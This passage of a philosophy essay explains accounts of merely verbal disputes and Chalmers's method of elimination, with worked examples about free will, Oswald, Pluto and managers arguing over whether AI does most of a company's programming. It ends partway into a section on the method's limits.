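# Merely Verbal Disputes and the Method of Elimination in Arguments about the Future of AI

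## What makes a dispute merely verbal

A verbal dispute arises because people disagree about what a word means, although they agree on the facts under discussion. The standard example comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture in the American philosopher William James's book *Pragmatism* (1907). James recalls returning from a walk to find his camping party arguing fiercely about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel.

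James answered that it depends on what one means by "going round". If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south, west and back to the north, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. "Make the distinction," James told the campers, "and there is no occasion for any farther dispute." Nobody in the party had been wrong about where the man or the squirrel was at any moment.

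Three current arguments about artificial intelligence may be merely verbal. The first is about whether language models understand the text they read and write. The second is about whether AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, or something without such precedents. The third is about whether takeoff, the transition from AI of modest influence to AI of overwhelming capability or influence, will be fast or slow.

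A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough training, the model can write fluent prose by predicting one piece at a time. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

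We need an account of what makes a dispute verbal to tell whether people arguing about AI systems disagree about the systems or about a word. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which classify the hard cases differently.

### Three definitions and the cases that break them

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a common proposal. Suppose one party asserts a sentence S and the other rejects it. On this proposal, the dispute is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to S1 for the first party and to a different sentence, S2, for the second, and the parties agree on whether each of these sentences is true. In the squirrel case, S1 is that the man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and S2 is that he passes its front, one side, its back and the other side. Every camper accepts S1 and rejects S2.

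The equivalence must hold by definition, because a looser kind would count some plainly factual disputes as verbal. In a weak sense, two sentences are equivalent if both are true or both are false. A juror who thinks the defendant guilty could then treat "he did it" as equivalent to "two and two make four", and a juror who thinks him innocent could treat it as equivalent to "two and two make five". Since the jurors agree about the arithmetic, their dispute over a murder would count as merely verbal.

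Chalmers thinks that a dispute that meets this condition is verbal, as long as the agreement over S1 and S2 is real. But many verbal disputes do not meet it. For example, Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, takes "the good old fashioned ground that the whale is a fish", against the naturalist Linnaeus, though he knows that whales have lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus could agree that whales resemble fish on the surface and mammals in the respects that matter to biology, and disagree only about which resemblance the word "fish" should follow. Their dispute would be verbal even if neither man had a definition of "fish", in which case there would be no S1 and S2 to compare.

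A second account avoids the need for definitions by using propositions, the claims that sentences express. On this account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if and only if S expresses one proposition, p, for the party who asserts it and another, q, for the party who denies it, and both parties accept that p is true and q is false. Vermeulen (2013) gives an example in *Words Matter*. Peter remarks that most students have supervision meetings biweekly, and Paul objects that they do not. Peter uses "biweekly" to mean every other week, while Paul uses it to mean twice a week. Both believe that most students have a meeting every other week, so Peter's claim and Paul's denial are both true according to what each of them believes.

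Chalmers gives a counterexample to this definition by slightly changing the squirrel story. Suppose each camper defers to other English speakers about what "go round" means, just as someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means by "elm" what competent speakers mean. Suppose also that English speakers in general use "go round" in only one of James's two senses. Then one camper affirms the same proposition that the other denies, and one of them is wrong. By the definition, their dispute is not verbal. Yet they still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and their argument is as pointless as before.

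Real cases like this arise when people speak a second language. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, whose first language is German, protests that there are far fewer. The German word *Billion* means a million million, and Guido assumes that the English word does too. Both men intend to speak ordinary English, so Guido has contradicted Fozzy and said something false, but they don't disagree about the population of the earth. Chalmers calls disputes that satisfy the definition in terms of propositions "narrowly verbal", and the wider class, which includes Guido's and the deferential campers' disputes, "broadly verbal". He sets out to define the wider class, and "verbal dispute" refers to that class from here on.

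The philosopher Eli Hirsch tried to capture the deferential cases with a thought experiment, which Chalmers paraphrases. In it, each party lives in a community where everyone uses words just as that party does. The dispute is verbal if and only if the parties, interpreting each other correctly, would then agree that both speak the truth in their own languages. In a community where everyone used words as Guido does, "billion" would mean a million million, so Guido's protest would be true there, and Fozzy could agree that it was.

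Hirsch's test works for deference but fails when the mistake about meaning has some other source. Suppose A and B agree that Sue said something false but believed it. A says that Sue did not lie. B says that she did, thinking that any false statement is a lie, though B would take this back after a moment's reflection. B has the ordinary concept of lying, whatever other speakers mean by the word, and has misapplied it in haste. A community of people just like B would also have the ordinary concept, so B's sentence would be false in their language. By Hirsch's test, then, the dispute is not verbal, even though A and B agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how far she was to blame, and disagree only about whether to call it lying.

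Chalmers gets the same result with "tall". Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so a person becomes tall at an exact height. Two people who accept this theory might agree on a man's height to the millimetre and still argue about whether he is tall. They mean the same thing by the word, and would still do so in any other community.

Vermeulen raises a different objection to accounts like Hirsch's. Muriel, a German, tells her American friend Hanna that John has bought a beamer. In German a *Beamer* is a video projector, but Hanna thinks she means a BMW and refuses to believe it. Suppose John has bought neither. Muriel's sentence is then false on either reading, yet the dispute is verbal if Hanna would have accepted the claim about the projector. The objection is sound against any account that requires both parties to speak the truth. It is weaker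 against Hirsch's test as Chalmers words it, which requires only that the parties would *agree* that both speak the truth, since they could agree on this even if it were false.

### Disagreement about meaning as the source

Chalmers replaces these with a definition based on where a dispute comes from. A dispute over S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in S, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. Guido and Fozzy argue because they have different beliefs about what "billion" means, so their dispute is verbal even though one of them is mistaken about English. The definition also covers the cases of hasty B and the two people arguing over a height they both know.

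In this definition, a word's meaning cannot be the set of things to which it applies. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson killed his ex-wife will also disagree about who belongs in the set of murderers, though they may understand "murderer" in exactly the same way. Meaning must also be able to shift with context. If one person calls Michael Jordan tall, thinking of academics, and another denies it, thinking of basketball players, their dispute is verbal even though both know the dictionary entry for "tall". Finally, a speaker can have a belief about what a word means without being able to put it into other words, which is how the definition applies to Ishmael's case.

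Chalmers uses "in virtue of" to mean that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute more directly than by setting off a chain of causes. Two colleagues might quarrel over the meaning of "biweekly", come to dislike each other, and then contradict each other about the budget. Their quarrel over the word caused the budget dispute, but that dispute is about money, so it isn't merely verbal. As a rough test, Chalmers suggests asking whether the parties, if they are reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed about the word. The test has exceptions, since agreeing on a word might put someone in a more conciliatory mood and so end a dispute about facts.

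The explanation may also run the other way, so that the campers disagree about the meaning of "go round" only because they already disagree about whether cases like this one are cases of going round. Chalmers says he does not know whether this objection is correct. He falls back on the rough check, and uses his definition to point to a familiar phenomenon rather than to draw exact boundaries.

Other critics doubt that ordinary speakers have the beliefs about meaning that the definition assumes. Cohnitz points to evidence that children learn to use words competently before they can make judgements about words, which counts against the view that using a word always involves a belief about it. Vermeulen adds that not every difference in such beliefs is a disagreement. She and a whale specialist have very different ideas about which animals to call whales, but they don't disagree about the word's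 meaning, because she applies it to whatever the specialist identifies as a whale.

Her remedy is to drop beliefs about meaning and look at what each speaker intends to convey, which philosophers call speaker's meaning. Muriel intends to convey that John has a new projector, Hanna that he has no BMW, and these are compatible whatever "beamer" means in English. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, also makes speaker's meaning the basic notion. This approach avoids doubtful claims about what speakers believe about meaning, but it requires finding out what they intended, which can be hard to establish from a few sentences of an argument. The two approaches give the same answer in most everyday cases.

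### What the parties are talking about

In *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Kocurek sorts most existing accounts of merely verbal disputes into three groups. Some appeal to translation, such as Hirsch's, and some to explanation, such as Chalmers's. Others appeal to topic, and the best known of these are Carrie Jenkins's and Balcerak Jackson's.

Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, quotes Jenkins's definition in full. Two people are having a merely verbal dispute if and only if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, they do not disagree over its subject matter, and they appear to disagree only because they use some relevant piece of language differently. Jenkins requires the two people to use a word differently, where Chalmers requires them to disagree about its meaning, so the point about children no longer applies. Jenkins also makes the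 absence of disagreement about the subject part of the definition, while Chalmers leaves it to follow from the way the dispute arose.

The drawback of Jenkins's definition is that one must say what the subject matter of a dispute is. Miller tests this on a conversation from a Dublin pub in 2016. A large table has split into two groups, both discussing American election results. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan, from the far end, says it was 69.8%. They argue, but both figures are right, because Aidan is talking about the primary in Alaska and Evan about the one in Hawaii. The dispute is clearly verbal, but we can see this only because we already know which contest each of them had in mind, and Jenkins's definition provides no way of finding that out.

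Kocurek raises the opposite worry. If anything can be a subject matter, then "whether the man goes round the squirrel" is one, and the campers disagree about it. Their dispute would then not be verbal, and by the same reasoning no dispute would be.

Miller proposes to replace subject matter with common ground, Robert Stalnaker's term for the propositions that everyone in a conversation accepts, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. On this account, each party to a merely verbal dispute states something that already belongs to the common ground, and the other fails to recognise it. This may not fit the pub example. Miller infers that both results are common ground because Aidan and Evan each accept both. But Stalnaker's definition also requires each to believe that the other accepts them. Aidan and Evan have spent the evening at opposite ends of a table, so each may have no idea what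 the other knows about Hawaii.

Balcerak Jackson describes a merely verbal dispute as "a conversational exchange with a specific kind of defect" (quoted in Koch 2025, *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*). The parties assert contradictory sentences, but they do not give conflicting answers to any question that both are trying to answer. Vermeulen observes that this account works only if one tells questions apart by their content rather than their wording. Fozzy and Guido are then answering different questions, Fozzy's about seven thousand million people and Guido's about seven million million. If questions were told apart by wording, both would be answering the question whether more than seven billion people live on earth, and their dispute would be a counterexample.

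On this account, the defect lies in the exchange, so showing that two people are talking past each other does not show that their question is a bad one. Fozzy and Guido talked past each other about the population of the earth, which is a perfectly good thing to ask about. People can also really disagree over a question that seems empty. Knoll takes from the philosopher Ted Sider the question whether the pope is a bachelor, which seems empty because two meanings of "bachelor" fit our usage equally well: an unmarried man, and an unmarried man who is free to marry. Yet if two people both use the word in the first sense, and one of them wrongly believes that the pope has a secret wife, they really do disagree about whether he is a bachelor.

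### Wholly, partly and merely verbal

Real arguments are seldom as pure as these. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when it arises partly from a difference over meaning and partly from a substantive difference, one about the subject itself. Once Paul learns that Peter meant every other week, he might say, "In that case you may be right", which would mean their dispute was wholly verbal. Or he might say that even every other week is an exaggeration, which Vermeulen says makes the dispute only partly verbal. Clarifying the word then resolves their disagreement over meaning and reveals that they also disagreed about the frequency itself.

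For Chalmers, a verbal dispute is merely verbal when how people use the word makes no difference to anything that matters to the subject. The squirrel dispute is merely verbal in this sense. A great deal can depend on the use of the word "murder" when a court has to decide whether it covers a killing, so a dispute of that sort may be wholly verbal without being merely verbal. A dispute can also be pointless without being verbal, as when two people argue about whether the first 10^100 digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits, which is a question of fact.

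Jenkins and others instead reserve "merely verbal" for misunderstandings, and Kocurek follows them. In his example, one speaker says that Bancroft went to the bank this morning, meaning the financial institution, and another denies it, meaning the riverbank. He contrasts this with two people who argue about whether a burrito is a sandwich. Both know what a burrito is and how the other uses "sandwich", so neither has misunderstood anything. They are arguing about what to call a sandwich. Kocurek counts this dispute as wholly verbal but not merely verbal. On Chalmers's usage, one would first have to ask whether the answer matters. Chalmers's usage is more helpful for judging an argument because it separates the source of a dispute from the question of whether the dispute is worth having, which people tend to confuse.

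A difference over meaning can also produce apparent agreement. Koch imagines two prime ministers discussing recent events in a third country. One approves of the events and the other disapproves, but both say that the events demand "a strong signal". The first means economic benefits and the second means sanctions. This is verbal agreement, in which people seem to agree because they accept the same sentence, but they understand it differently. Koch suspects that it is as common as verbal dispute. It is probably more dangerous, because people who seem to agree have less reason to ask what the other person meant before they act. If two colleagues agree to "meet biweekly", and one means twice a week while the other means every two weeks, they may not notice until one of them misses a meeting.

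### Why no sentence is verbal in itself

Chalmers argues that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and on what else they agree about, so it is a mistake to speak of "verbal questions", as though certain sentences were only about words. The campers agree about how the man and the animal moved, and their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is verbal. Two other people could have a substantive dispute over the same sentence if they agreed that the man went round some small animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

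The same speaker can be in both kinds of dispute at once. Suppose a third camper also denies that the man went round the squirrel, saying that the man tripped over a root and never got past the far side of the tree. The camper who says the man did go round the squirrel now has two opponents who use the same words. The dispute with the first opponent is verbal, but the dispute with the third camper is about how far the man got.

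In an example from Miller, one person says of the 2020–21 season that "Manchester City won the league", and another says that they did not. The first means the English Premier League, while the second follows Italian football and means Serie A. Each knows who won both leagues, so they disagree only about words. But two followers of English football could say the same two sentences because one of them has misremembered the season, and they would then disagree about a fact. Kocurek points out that verbal disputes cause so much confusion in large part because people express both kinds of disagreement by making the same assertions.

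Anyone who calls a dispute merely verbal has to say who the parties are, because some people in a debate may differ only over a word while others, using the same slogans, differ about the world. Without that, no one can check the claim that "the debate about X is just semantics". Vermeulen likewise warns against dismissing whole debates as verbal, as some philosophers do. Checking the claim means taking two particular people, finding out what each believes about everything else that bears on the matter, and seeing whether they still disagree once they stop using the disputed word.

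## The method of elimination, step by step

The most direct way to end a verbal dispute is to settle what the disputed word means. Fozzy and Guido can look up "billion", and James ended the argument about the squirrel by separating two senses of "go round". But Chalmers notes that this is often hard. Finding out how a community uses a word may take research, and the senses of a word like "fish" are difficult to separate when nobody can define them. People also can't always explain what they mean, so it may be hard to tell whether two of them mean different things. He therefore proposes the method of elimination, which does not require anyone to analyse a meaning. The parties stop using the word and look for something they still disagree about.

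### Barring the word

Take a dispute over a sentence S that may be verbal because of some term T in it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Bar the use of T.
2. In the vocabulary that remains, look for a sentence S′ over which the parties disagree, where their disagreement over S′ is not itself verbal and is part of their dispute over S.
3. If they find such a sentence, their original dispute has a substantive part, or at least a substantive dispute lies close to it. If no such sentence exists, the original dispute is wholly verbal, unless the parties have simply run out of words in which to state it.

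One asks the parties whether they can state what they disagree about, or some part of it, without using or mentioning T. Someone who says that Pluto is a planet uses the word "planet", and someone who says that the word "planet" covers Pluto mentions it. If the parties could still mention T, they could pass the test in any verbal dispute by saying that they disagree about what T means.

In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers applies the method to the sentence "Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone". If people arguing about this stop using the word "alone", they will probably still disagree about whether others helped Oswald in his plan to kill President Kennedy. That disagreement is about what people did, so their dispute isn't wholly verbal. By contrast, two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and the other bodies near it.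 Once they stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about, and if there is nothing, their dispute was verbal.

In the revised version, the remaining dispute must also be stated in "more basic expressions" than T. The rationale is that most truths follow from truths in more basic terms. For example, someone who knew everything the people around Oswald had said and done could tell whether he acted alone.

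The procedure requires judgment, because in the second step the parties must decide whether their disagreement over S′ is verbal, which is the same question they had about S. Chalmers accepts this and offers the method as a rule of thumb that uses clear cases to help with unclear ones. For example, a dispute about whether Oswald had helpers is clearly factual, and this helps us judge the dispute over "alone".

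### When one dispute is part of another

S′ does not have to be a paraphrase of S. It only has to capture some aspect of what the parties are arguing about. One could say that they disagree over S partly because they disagree over S′, but this assumes that some disputes are more fundamental than others, which is controversial. Chalmers therefore gives a second account that is easier to apply. A dispute over S′ is part of a dispute over S when both of these conditions hold:

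- if the parties agreed that S′ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is true;
- if the parties agreed that S′ is false, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is false.

Let S be "Oswald acted alone" and S′ be "nobody helped Oswald". If the parties agreed on whether anybody helped him, they would agree on whether he acted alone. Now let S′ be "no accomplice fired at Kennedy". If the parties agreed that an accomplice had fired, they would agree that Oswald did not act alone. But if they agreed that no accomplice had fired, they could still disagree over S, because one of them might believe that others had planned the killing with Oswald.

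Taken literally, the two conditions seem too strict, because they exclude the question of a second gunman, which is one of the things people argue about when they argue about Oswald. The slides for a talk by Chalmers, also called *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, give a looser condition, under which settling the disagreement about S′ need only go some way towards settling the one about S. This suits real arguments better, since most have several parts.

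On either wording, Chalmers excludes links between S′ and S that are "metalinguistically mediated", meaning that S′ bears on S only through a claim about what a word means or ought to mean. Suppose one astronomer thinks the profession should use its terms in whatever way most helps science, and another thinks it should respect tradition. If they agreed about this, they might well agree about whether Pluto is a planet, but only because they would agree about how the word "planet" ought to be used. Or suppose both treat the president of the astronomical society as the authority on the word, and agree about what a certain person has said about Pluto, but disagree about whether that person is the president. Who holds the office is a plain matter of fact, but it affects whether they call Pluto a planet only through what they take the word to mean.

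Without this exclusion, almost any verbal dispute would pass for a substantive one. Fozzy and Guido might disagree about whether the dictionary on the shelf is reliable, and agreeing about the dictionary would end their argument about the population of the earth. But the argument would end because one of them had learned something about an English word, not because either had learned anything about how many people there are. Chalmers notes that the exclusion needs adjusting for some disputes in linguistics, such as one about the meaning of the word "meaning", because the word itself is the subject of the dispute.

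### Synonyms and repetition

If two people give up the word "murderer" but go on arguing about whether the man committed murder, they have gained nothing. To save time, Chalmers suggests barring T together with all its undisputed synonyms and cognates (closely related words). He says "undisputed" because the parties to a verbal dispute sometimes also disagree about which words are synonyms. In an argument about free will, for example, one person may take "she could have done otherwise" to mean "she acted freely", while the other takes it to be a separate claim. Barring the phrase would then remove words they might have used to state a real disagreement.

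Sometimes the parties find a sentence S′ that they disagree about but can't tell whether this new disagreement is verbal. They should then repeat the procedure on S′. Suppose two people have given up the word "alone" and now disagree about whether anyone helped Oswald. One of them counts the shop that sold him the rifle as having helped, and the other doesn't. They should give up "helped" as well and ask whether anyone who knew of the plan gave Oswald money, weapons or information. If they disagree about that, they have found a substantive dispute. If they agree about that and every other such question, the dispute over "alone" was verbal.

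### What each result licenses

When the parties find a clearly nonverbal disagreement over some relevant S′, they can conclude that the original dispute was not wholly verbal. It may still have been partly verbal, since one or both of them may also have been using T in an unusual way. There is also a small risk that S′ belongs to a separate but related dispute, which is why the third step's verdict has a second half. Such a mistake does little harm in practice, because the parties now have a clearer question to argue about.

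When the parties agree on every relevant S′ they can find, they have reason to think that the dispute was verbal. If they care about planets, they can then drop the matter, and if they care about the word "planet", they can discuss it openly as a word. Chalmers treats such agreement as weaker evidence than a disagreement over some S′, which he calls "strong evidence" that the original dispute had substantive elements. This is reasonable because one clear example of disagreement shows that the dispute has a substantive part, while a failed search for one may only mean that nobody thought of the right sentence.

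A third possibility is vocabulary exhaustion, in which the parties have barred so many words that they could not state a real disagreement if they had one. The method then cannot show whether the dispute was verbal, and they must decide that in some other way.

The method is also useful when a dispute is substantive, and even when there is no dispute. Chalmers recommends asking a philosopher to state a thesis about free will without the words "free will", because the answer may show an audience what the thesis means. Readers can likewise try to restate any published claim without its main term when the meaning of that term is in doubt.

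### Free will and the subscript gambit

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. The two sides might mean different things by "free will", and Chalmers uses their dispute as his main example.

Suppose a compatibilist and an incompatibilist stop using the phrase "free will". They may still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible for anything in a deterministic world. This suggests that their dispute is substantive, though they may want to repeat the procedure with "morally responsible" to be sure. Or they may agree about responsibility. Both may think that determinism is compatible with a certain degree of it, D, but not with a higher degree, D′, at which wrongdoers would deserve punishment for its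 own sake. If they also agree on everything else relevant, they differ only about whether "free will" requires more than D.

Whether a dispute over free will is merely verbal depends on which two philosophers are arguing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen Strawson may disagree about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about it and differ only over what "free will" means. For others, such as John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, he thinks the more central question is whether people in a deterministic world could ever have done otherwise.

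Many philosophical disputes take the form "What is X?", and Chalmers thinks these are especially likely to be verbal. He offers a special version of the method for them, called the subscript gambit. One party says that X is such-and-such, and the other says that it is so-and-so. The parties bar the word X and introduce two new terms, X1 and X2, one for each definition. They then ask whether they have any nonverbal disagreement involving X1 or X2 whose resolution would at least partly resolve the original dispute.

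For example, one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. We can call the first ability freedom1 and the second freedom2. The parties may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom2, or about whether freedom1 is what we truly value, and then they have a clearer dispute. But they may agree that freedom1 brings a watered-down kind of responsibility, that it is somewhat valuable, and that freedom2 would be very valuable if anyone had it. In that case, their apparent disagreement about the nature of freedom was merely verbal.

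The gambit also works for disputes about when a belief is justified. Some philosophers say that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence rationally supports it (justified1). Others say that it is justified if it comes from a method that tends to produce true beliefs (justified2). If a woman reads the temperature from a thermometer that has stopped working without her knowing, her belief is justified1, because she has good evidence, but not justified2, because reading a broken thermometer is a bad way to find out the temperature. If two philosophers accept both of these statements and agree about when each kind of justification matters, their dispute was probably verbal.

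The subscript gambit needs a definition from each side. If neither Ishmael nor Linnaeus can define "fish", they can't use the gambit, but they can still use the general method and compare their beliefs about the whale's lungs, warm blood and shape.

People who have gone through these steps sometimes say they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that they may be disagreeing about which definition best fits a community's use of the word, which linguists and sociologists can investigate, or about which one fits people's ordinary concept, which psychologists can investigate. If they already agree about the properties of freedom1 and freedom2, including their value, he sees no further question about freedom for them to answer. He makes an exception only for a few very basic concepts.

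Chalmers argues that the campers could settle the matter just by finding out how people use "go round", even if a great deal depended on the answer, as it would if someone offered a prize that paid out only if the man goes round the squirrel. He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact location of one fundamental particle, which is normally just as pointless. If the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the particle's location, studying how people use words wouldn't tell us where the particle was.

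### Roles in place of definitions

Chalmers draws from this the more general advice to replace the question "What is X?" with two others, first what roles we want X to play and then what can play them. A role here is usually something X is supposed to cause, explain or justify.

One example is the question of what a belief is. A man may step over a broken stair every morning without thinking, but say that all the stairs are sound when a visitor asks. One mental state explains how he walks, and another explains what he says. Once we have described both states and what each explains, not much depends on which is "really" the belief, as Chalmers says of belief in general.

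Chalmers's own longest-running example is physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. His 2005 conference talk "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism" applied the method of elimination to a disagreement there between the philosophers Janice Dowell and Jessica Wilson. On one definition, physicalism means that everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would describe. Another definition adds that these properties must not be mental. In the slides, Chalmers lists several roles that people want the thesis to play. They want it to imply, for instance, that the world is ultimately natural, that physics is the ultimate comprehensive science, or that the mind is not spooky. Once we fix a role, there may be a fact about which definition fits it. If a completed physics included basic mental properties, physics could still be comprehensive, so the first definition suits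 that role. But people who wanted a world without spooky minds would be disappointed, so the second definition suits theirs better.

Chalmers expects most philosophical words to be like this, with several useful concepts close to each word and none that fits it best. But the advice doesn't make every "What is X?" question empty. He thinks mathematicians made substantive progress when they worked out what a limit is. They needed limits to define continuous functions and derivatives, among other things, and had to discover which mathematical property could serve these purposes.

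People may also mean different things by the words that describe a role, and Chalmers recommends repeating the process when they do. He thinks describing the role usually helps anyway, because people tend to contest those words less than the original term.

### Two managers and a sentence about programming

In an invented example, Ruth and Owen manage a software company whose engineers work with language models. Ruth says, "AI does most of the programming here," and Owen says that it does not. Both accept the same figures for the last quarter. The company merged 500,000 lines of code into its products, and models wrote 400,000 of them, or 80%. Its projects took 10,000 hours, and people spent 6,000 of them, or 60%, specifying what the models should build and reviewing what they produced. The share of lines is realistic, since Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's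 own programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

Ruth and Owen now bar "programming", along with "coding" and "software development", and look for something to disagree about. They agree that models wrote most of the merged lines and that people spent most of the project hours specifying and reviewing. Suppose they also agree that the products would soon fail if people stopped reviewing the code, and that the company should employ as many engineers next year as it does now. They still have the words to discuss lines, hours, faults, salaries and anything else they care about, but they can't find a relevant sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, so their dispute is verbal.

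The subscript gambit gives each meaning of "programming" its own term, which shows where the disagreement came from. Programming1 is writing the lines of code that the company merges, and programming2 is the work of turning a request into finished software, measured in hours. Ruth meant that AI does most of the programming1, and Owen meant that it does not do most of the programming2. They each accept both statements.

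This verdict depends on Ruth and Owen really agreeing about the figures. If Ruth counts a line as written by a model when an engineer has rewritten half of it, and Owen does not, they agree about the 80% only verbally. Published figures also differ in what they count. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's figure beside a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals put the average at 42%. Google counted its own new code, which engineers had to approve. Sonar's respondents estimated the share of their 2025 code contributions that AI had "generated or significantly assisted". Two people who cite 75% and 42% may therefore not disagree about the facts.

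Now suppose Ruth predicts that the company's output would hold up if it let all its engineers go and passed customers' requests straight to the models. The company released 40 working features last quarter, and she expects about 40 next quarter under this arrangement. Owen expects fewer than 10. They agree in advance to count a feature as working if customers use it for a month and the company does not have to withdraw it. Their dispute is now substantive, because the prediction does not contain the word "programming" and agreeing on what words mean would not remove the difference between their estimates.

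Whether their disagreement about the prediction is part of the original dispute depends on what each of them would say about Ruth's sentence if they agreed about the prediction. Suppose Owen rejected the sentence because he thinks the software depends mainly on the engineers' 6,000 hours, and Ruth asserted it because she thinks those hours add very little. If they came to agree that output would hold up, Owen would accept the sentence, and if they came to agree that it would collapse, Ruth would withdraw it. Both of Chalmers's conditions then hold, so the original dispute was at least partly substantive. But Ruth might say that AI does most of the programming whatever happens to output, because it writes 80% of the lines. The disagreement about the prediction would then be a second dispute, separate from the verbal one. Either way, the managers would do better to argue about the prediction,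 since it affects whether the company should keep its engineers.

They could also look for evidence about the prediction. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall with AI agents to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This gives Owen some support, because it suggests that reviewing limits how much software a firm can release. The study doesn't show what happens to a firm that stops having people review code, so it doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. Still, it is relevant to the prediction, though it could never help decide whether reviewing counts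 as "programming".

### Taboo and precization

Others had proposed similar techniques before Chalmers published his article in 2011. The closest is in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality. The essay takes its name from a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. Yudkowsky follows this rule to describe baseball as an artificial group conflict involving a long wooden cylinder, a thrown spheroid and four safe positions.

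Yudkowsky's main example is the old question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says the tree generates acoustic vibrations and Barry says it generates no auditory experiences, and these claims are compatible. If they then argue about "acoustic vibrations", they can replace that phrase with "pressure waves in a material medium", and then replace "wave" with the wave equation. Chalmers recommends the same repetition. Yudkowsky also uses the technique to expose agreement that is only verbal. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say that we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years, and would congratulate each other on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without that term, or words like "computers" and "think",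 they might find that they expected very different things.

Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers about replacements. He bars short synonyms and also warns against inventing a new word, which would rule out "freedom1" and "freedom2". This makes little practical difference as long as the parties remember that "freedom1" is only an abbreviation and can write out the definition at any time. The warning is still reasonable, because "freedom1" sounds like a kind of freedom and may keep some of the old word's appeal.

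Yudkowsky tells people who argue about free will to avoid "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible", as well as "free will" itself. But Chalmers finds that some compatibilists and incompatibilists really disagree about moral responsibility, and they could not state that disagreement if they followed this advice. *Taboo Your Words* doesn't explain when a remaining disagreement is part of the original one, or when to stop barring words. Yudkowsky looks instead for a clash of expectations, as when one person expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and another expects him to live. This works well for predictions like Ruth's, but less well for people who expect to see all the same events and disagree about what someone deserves.

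In the middle of the twentieth century, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess developed a different technique, which he called precization, for making an expression less ambiguous. Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, define it in terms of how people actually interpret an expression. A plausible interpretation of a sentence is another sentence that means the same to many people in many situations. If I(p) is the set of plausible interpretations of p, then p is a precization of q when I(p) is a proper subset of I(q). This means that p excludes some of the plausible interpretations of q and adds no new ones.

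Fox (1992), in *Intellectual Origins of the "Depth" Theme in the Philosophy of Arne Naess*, illustrates this with the sentence "all men are equal". "All male humans are equal" is a precization because it rules out reading "men" to include women. "All humans are equal before the law" is a precization in a different direction, and both could be made more precise still. In the managers' case, "models wrote most of the lines we merged" would be a precization of Ruth's sentence if enough people understand it that way.

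Precization and the method of elimination both replace a disputed sentence with clearer ones, and both can show that a disagreement was only verbal. But precization may keep the contested word. "All humans have equal moral worth" still contains "equal", so two people could accept it and mean different things. Precization also has no step like Chalmers's second, in which the parties look for a disagreement that is part of the original one.

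Naess paid more attention to the possibility that a speaker had no definite meaning in mind. Fox quotes one of his examples, the sentence "The ship was of 5,000 tons." A ton can measure weight or volume, and a speaker who has never heard of the difference intends neither. According to Fox, Naess called the extent to which people draw such distinctions their depth of intention. This is a useful warning for anyone who uses the subscript gambit, which starts from two definitions. If Ruth had never thought about the difference between writing lines and reviewing them, a definition she gave when Owen pressed her would be a decision about how to use "programming" from then on, not a report of what she had meant all along.

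Naess and Gullvåg also stress that any verdict must be provisional. In their example, A says that a welfare society cannot exist without socialism, and B objects that several European countries have been welfare societies under non-socialist governments. A explains that he meant only that a welfare society cannot develop unless a social ideology has a strong influence in the country, and B agrees with that. Their disagreement now looks merely verbal. But if they kept talking, they might discover that A would call an influence strong only if it decided elections, while B had in mind the influence of a few popular books. Their agreement would then turn out to have been merely verbal too.

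## Where the method stops or misleads

Vocabulary exhaustion can make a real disagreement look verbal, because the parties have barred the only words in which they could state it. Chalmers illustrates this with a language that has only one moral word, "good". If two speakers of that language disagree about whether an act is good and then bar the word, they can say nothing more, but that doesn't show that they were only arguing about language.

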